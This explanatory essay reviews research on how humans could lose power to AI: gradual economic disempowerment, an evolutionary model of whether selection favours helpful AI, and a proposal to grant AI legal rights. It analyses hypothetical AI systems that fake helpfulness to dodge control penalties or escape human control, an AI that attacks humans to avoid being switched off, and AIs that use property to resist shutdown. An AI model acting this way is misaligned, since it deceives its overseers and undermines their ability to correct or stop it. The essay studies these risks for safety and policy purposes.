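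*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of society even if no AI system tried to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

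Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human oversight will make decisions more slowly than one that hands them to AI. People will also invest less in skills they expect machines to replace, and so become easier to replace themselves. Each decision may be sensible for the company or person making it, but almost nobody would have chosen the combined result.

Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide education and extend political rights. A government that got its tax revenue from AI companies and had an automated army would have less reason to do either. Cultures have also had some protection from harmful ideas, since ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. Such ideas might do far more harm if AI systems could keep them alive and spread them.

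Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. The second could happen because AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that humans depend on. Entertainment might still be abundant, since it takes little land. The main protection would be to give people a secure claim on resources that doesn't depend on their work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that managing this risk depends largely on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

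Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the main force in history and people as almost passive. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI. Fear of AI could also cause a political upheaval before AI can replace anyone, just as even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects sudden reversals and serious social conflict rather than a smooth decline.

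Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. But Jedlička is right that they say little about when people would fight back and whether they could win. Timing seems crucial because a strike is powerful only while employers need the strikers. A movement that waited until machines could do most jobs would have lost much of its leverage. Past revolts against new technology are an uncertain guide because employers and rulers still needed people afterwards.

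AI assistants that were loyal to their users could also help by warning people about what was happening and negotiating a joint response. But each company's assistant might correctly tell it that it would go bankrupt unless it automated. To prevent the overall loss of influence, the assistants would have to secure an agreement that all the companies kept.

### Could selection favour helping humans?

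Slow displacement would be less likely if AI systems that helped humans also spread faster. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a draft from November, models when this would happen. The AI systems in the model don't plan or care about anyone. Each copy either spends all its resources on making more copies or diverts a fraction *c* of those resources to doing something useful for humans. A lineage consists of copies with the same tendency to help.

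Copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. Such a failure occurs with probability *p* in each cycle of training and deployment. Afterwards humans restore some of the copies, and the lineage may be able to restore some itself. Helping humans is a kind of insurance, because it slows the lineage's growth in normal times but improves its chance of being restored after a failure.

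Let *s* be the probability that humans restore a helpful copy, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let *h* be the lineage's own capacity for restoration as a fraction of what humans can provide. If humans give no other rewards, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful actions is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The formula applies when *s* is more than one half. With a 2% chance of failure in each cycle and help that takes 10% of a copy's resources, the results are:

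| Human accuracy (*s*) | The lineage's own capacity (*h*) | Helpful actions |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0% | 20% |
| **95%** | 0% | 15% |
| **95%** | 10% | 4% |
| **85%** | 0% | 0% |
| **100%** | 25% | 0% |

Under these assumptions, AI systems will be helpful only if they remain heavily dependent on humans and humans are good at recognising which copies helped them. Dependence alone is not enough, because if humans restored every copy regardless of whether it had helped, the helpful copies would have given up growth and gained nothing.

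Even a lineage that helps humans may not help them enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful actions speed up human population growth, unhelpful ones slow it, and both effects grow as AI becomes more common. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, humans need more than half of all actions to be helpful. If selection favours a smaller share, and AI can outgrow humans without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero. If AI needs humans to recover from failures, it can't eliminate them in this model, because a shrinking human population restores fewer copies of AI, so the AI population shrinks too.

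That protection can disappear in several ways. A lineage may do better by investing in its own repairs than by earning help from humans. A growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human help, leaving less for each copy. Or humans may stop checking which systems were helpful, because checking takes effort and they benefit even when someone else does it. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories that started identically but had different random failures, 52% had AI become helpful enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth.

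Direct control works only within limits. In an example from Lo and Zhao, humans restrict the copying of systems they judge to be unhelpful, but misjudge 10% of systems. Really helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Penalties that remove between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies favour real help. Weaker penalties favour ignoring humans, and stronger ones favour deception, because honest systems also lose copies when humans misjudge them. If control ends and nothing else rewards helpfulness, most helpfulness may disappear within one human generation.

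These results depend heavily on the assumption that unhelpful AI activity harms humans. If that activity mostly took place where humans needed nothing, humans could survive with very little help. The model also treats people's willingness to check AI systems as an inherited trait, but a government could require such checks and pay for them. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their most useful point for policy is probably that rewards must remain worthwhile after humans lose direct control. Domestication by breeders alone would not ensure this.

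### Rights as a way to keep the peace

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed another kind of reward in their 2024 paper "AI Rights for Human Safety". They argue that humans should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies already can. These rights are meant to protect humans, whether or not AI systems have feelings.

Without such rights, humans and an AI with different goals may be in a prisoner's dilemma. The humans might switch the AI off, and the AI might attack them to prevent this. Merely promising not to harm the AI would do little, because the AI would have no good reason to believe the promise. But if the AI could keep what it earned, both sides could make small trades that built up over time, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

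Suppose trade would bring each side two extra units a year for ten years:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stay peaceful** | 10 each | 30 each |
| **Only one attacks** | 15 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 15 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| **Both attack** | 5 each | 5 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the two can trade, each does better by staying peaceful as long as it expects the other to do the same. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so rights that allow trade make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

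The argument is strongest while humans still have something valuable to sell. If trade with humans brought the AI only 0.2 units a year instead of two, staying peaceful would be worth 12 units to it and attacking would be worth 15. Rights could delay conflict while humans and AI systems still needed each other, and people could use that time to secure other protections. Rights alone could not keep the peace once humans had little to offer.

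Giving AIs rights could also speed up the peaceful kind of loss. An AI allowed to own property could buy land, and over time its purchases could legally price humans out. Taxes on AI wealth could pay for people's food and housing, but the AIs paying those taxes would have a growing reason to resist. Property rights would also make a dangerous AI harder to stop, since it could hire lawyers, buy computers in many countries and pay people to protect it.

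If an AI signs a contract and then makes a thousand copies of itself, a court has to decide which of them owes the money. Brin's soul kernels could help by tying each debt to one identifiable system. Giving AIs political rights would be riskier, because an AI could win an election by making copies of itself that vote. According to the WIRED essay, the computer scientist Vinton Cerf has pointed out that citizenship could not work for systems that a bank or government controls, or for a single system that rules everything. Brin suggests that a limited number of distinct individuals might qualify.

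The hardest question is who would protect human property once AI systems were stronger than any human court. Superintelligent agents might protect it for their own sake. If agent A could freely take a weaker party's land, agent B would have to worry that A might take B's too. A general rule against theft would protect A, B and humans. But A and B could instead write a rule that covered only agents able to prove their commitments by showing their code, which would exclude humans. Human law draws a similar line when it protects the poorest citizen's home but gives an orangutan no title to its forest.
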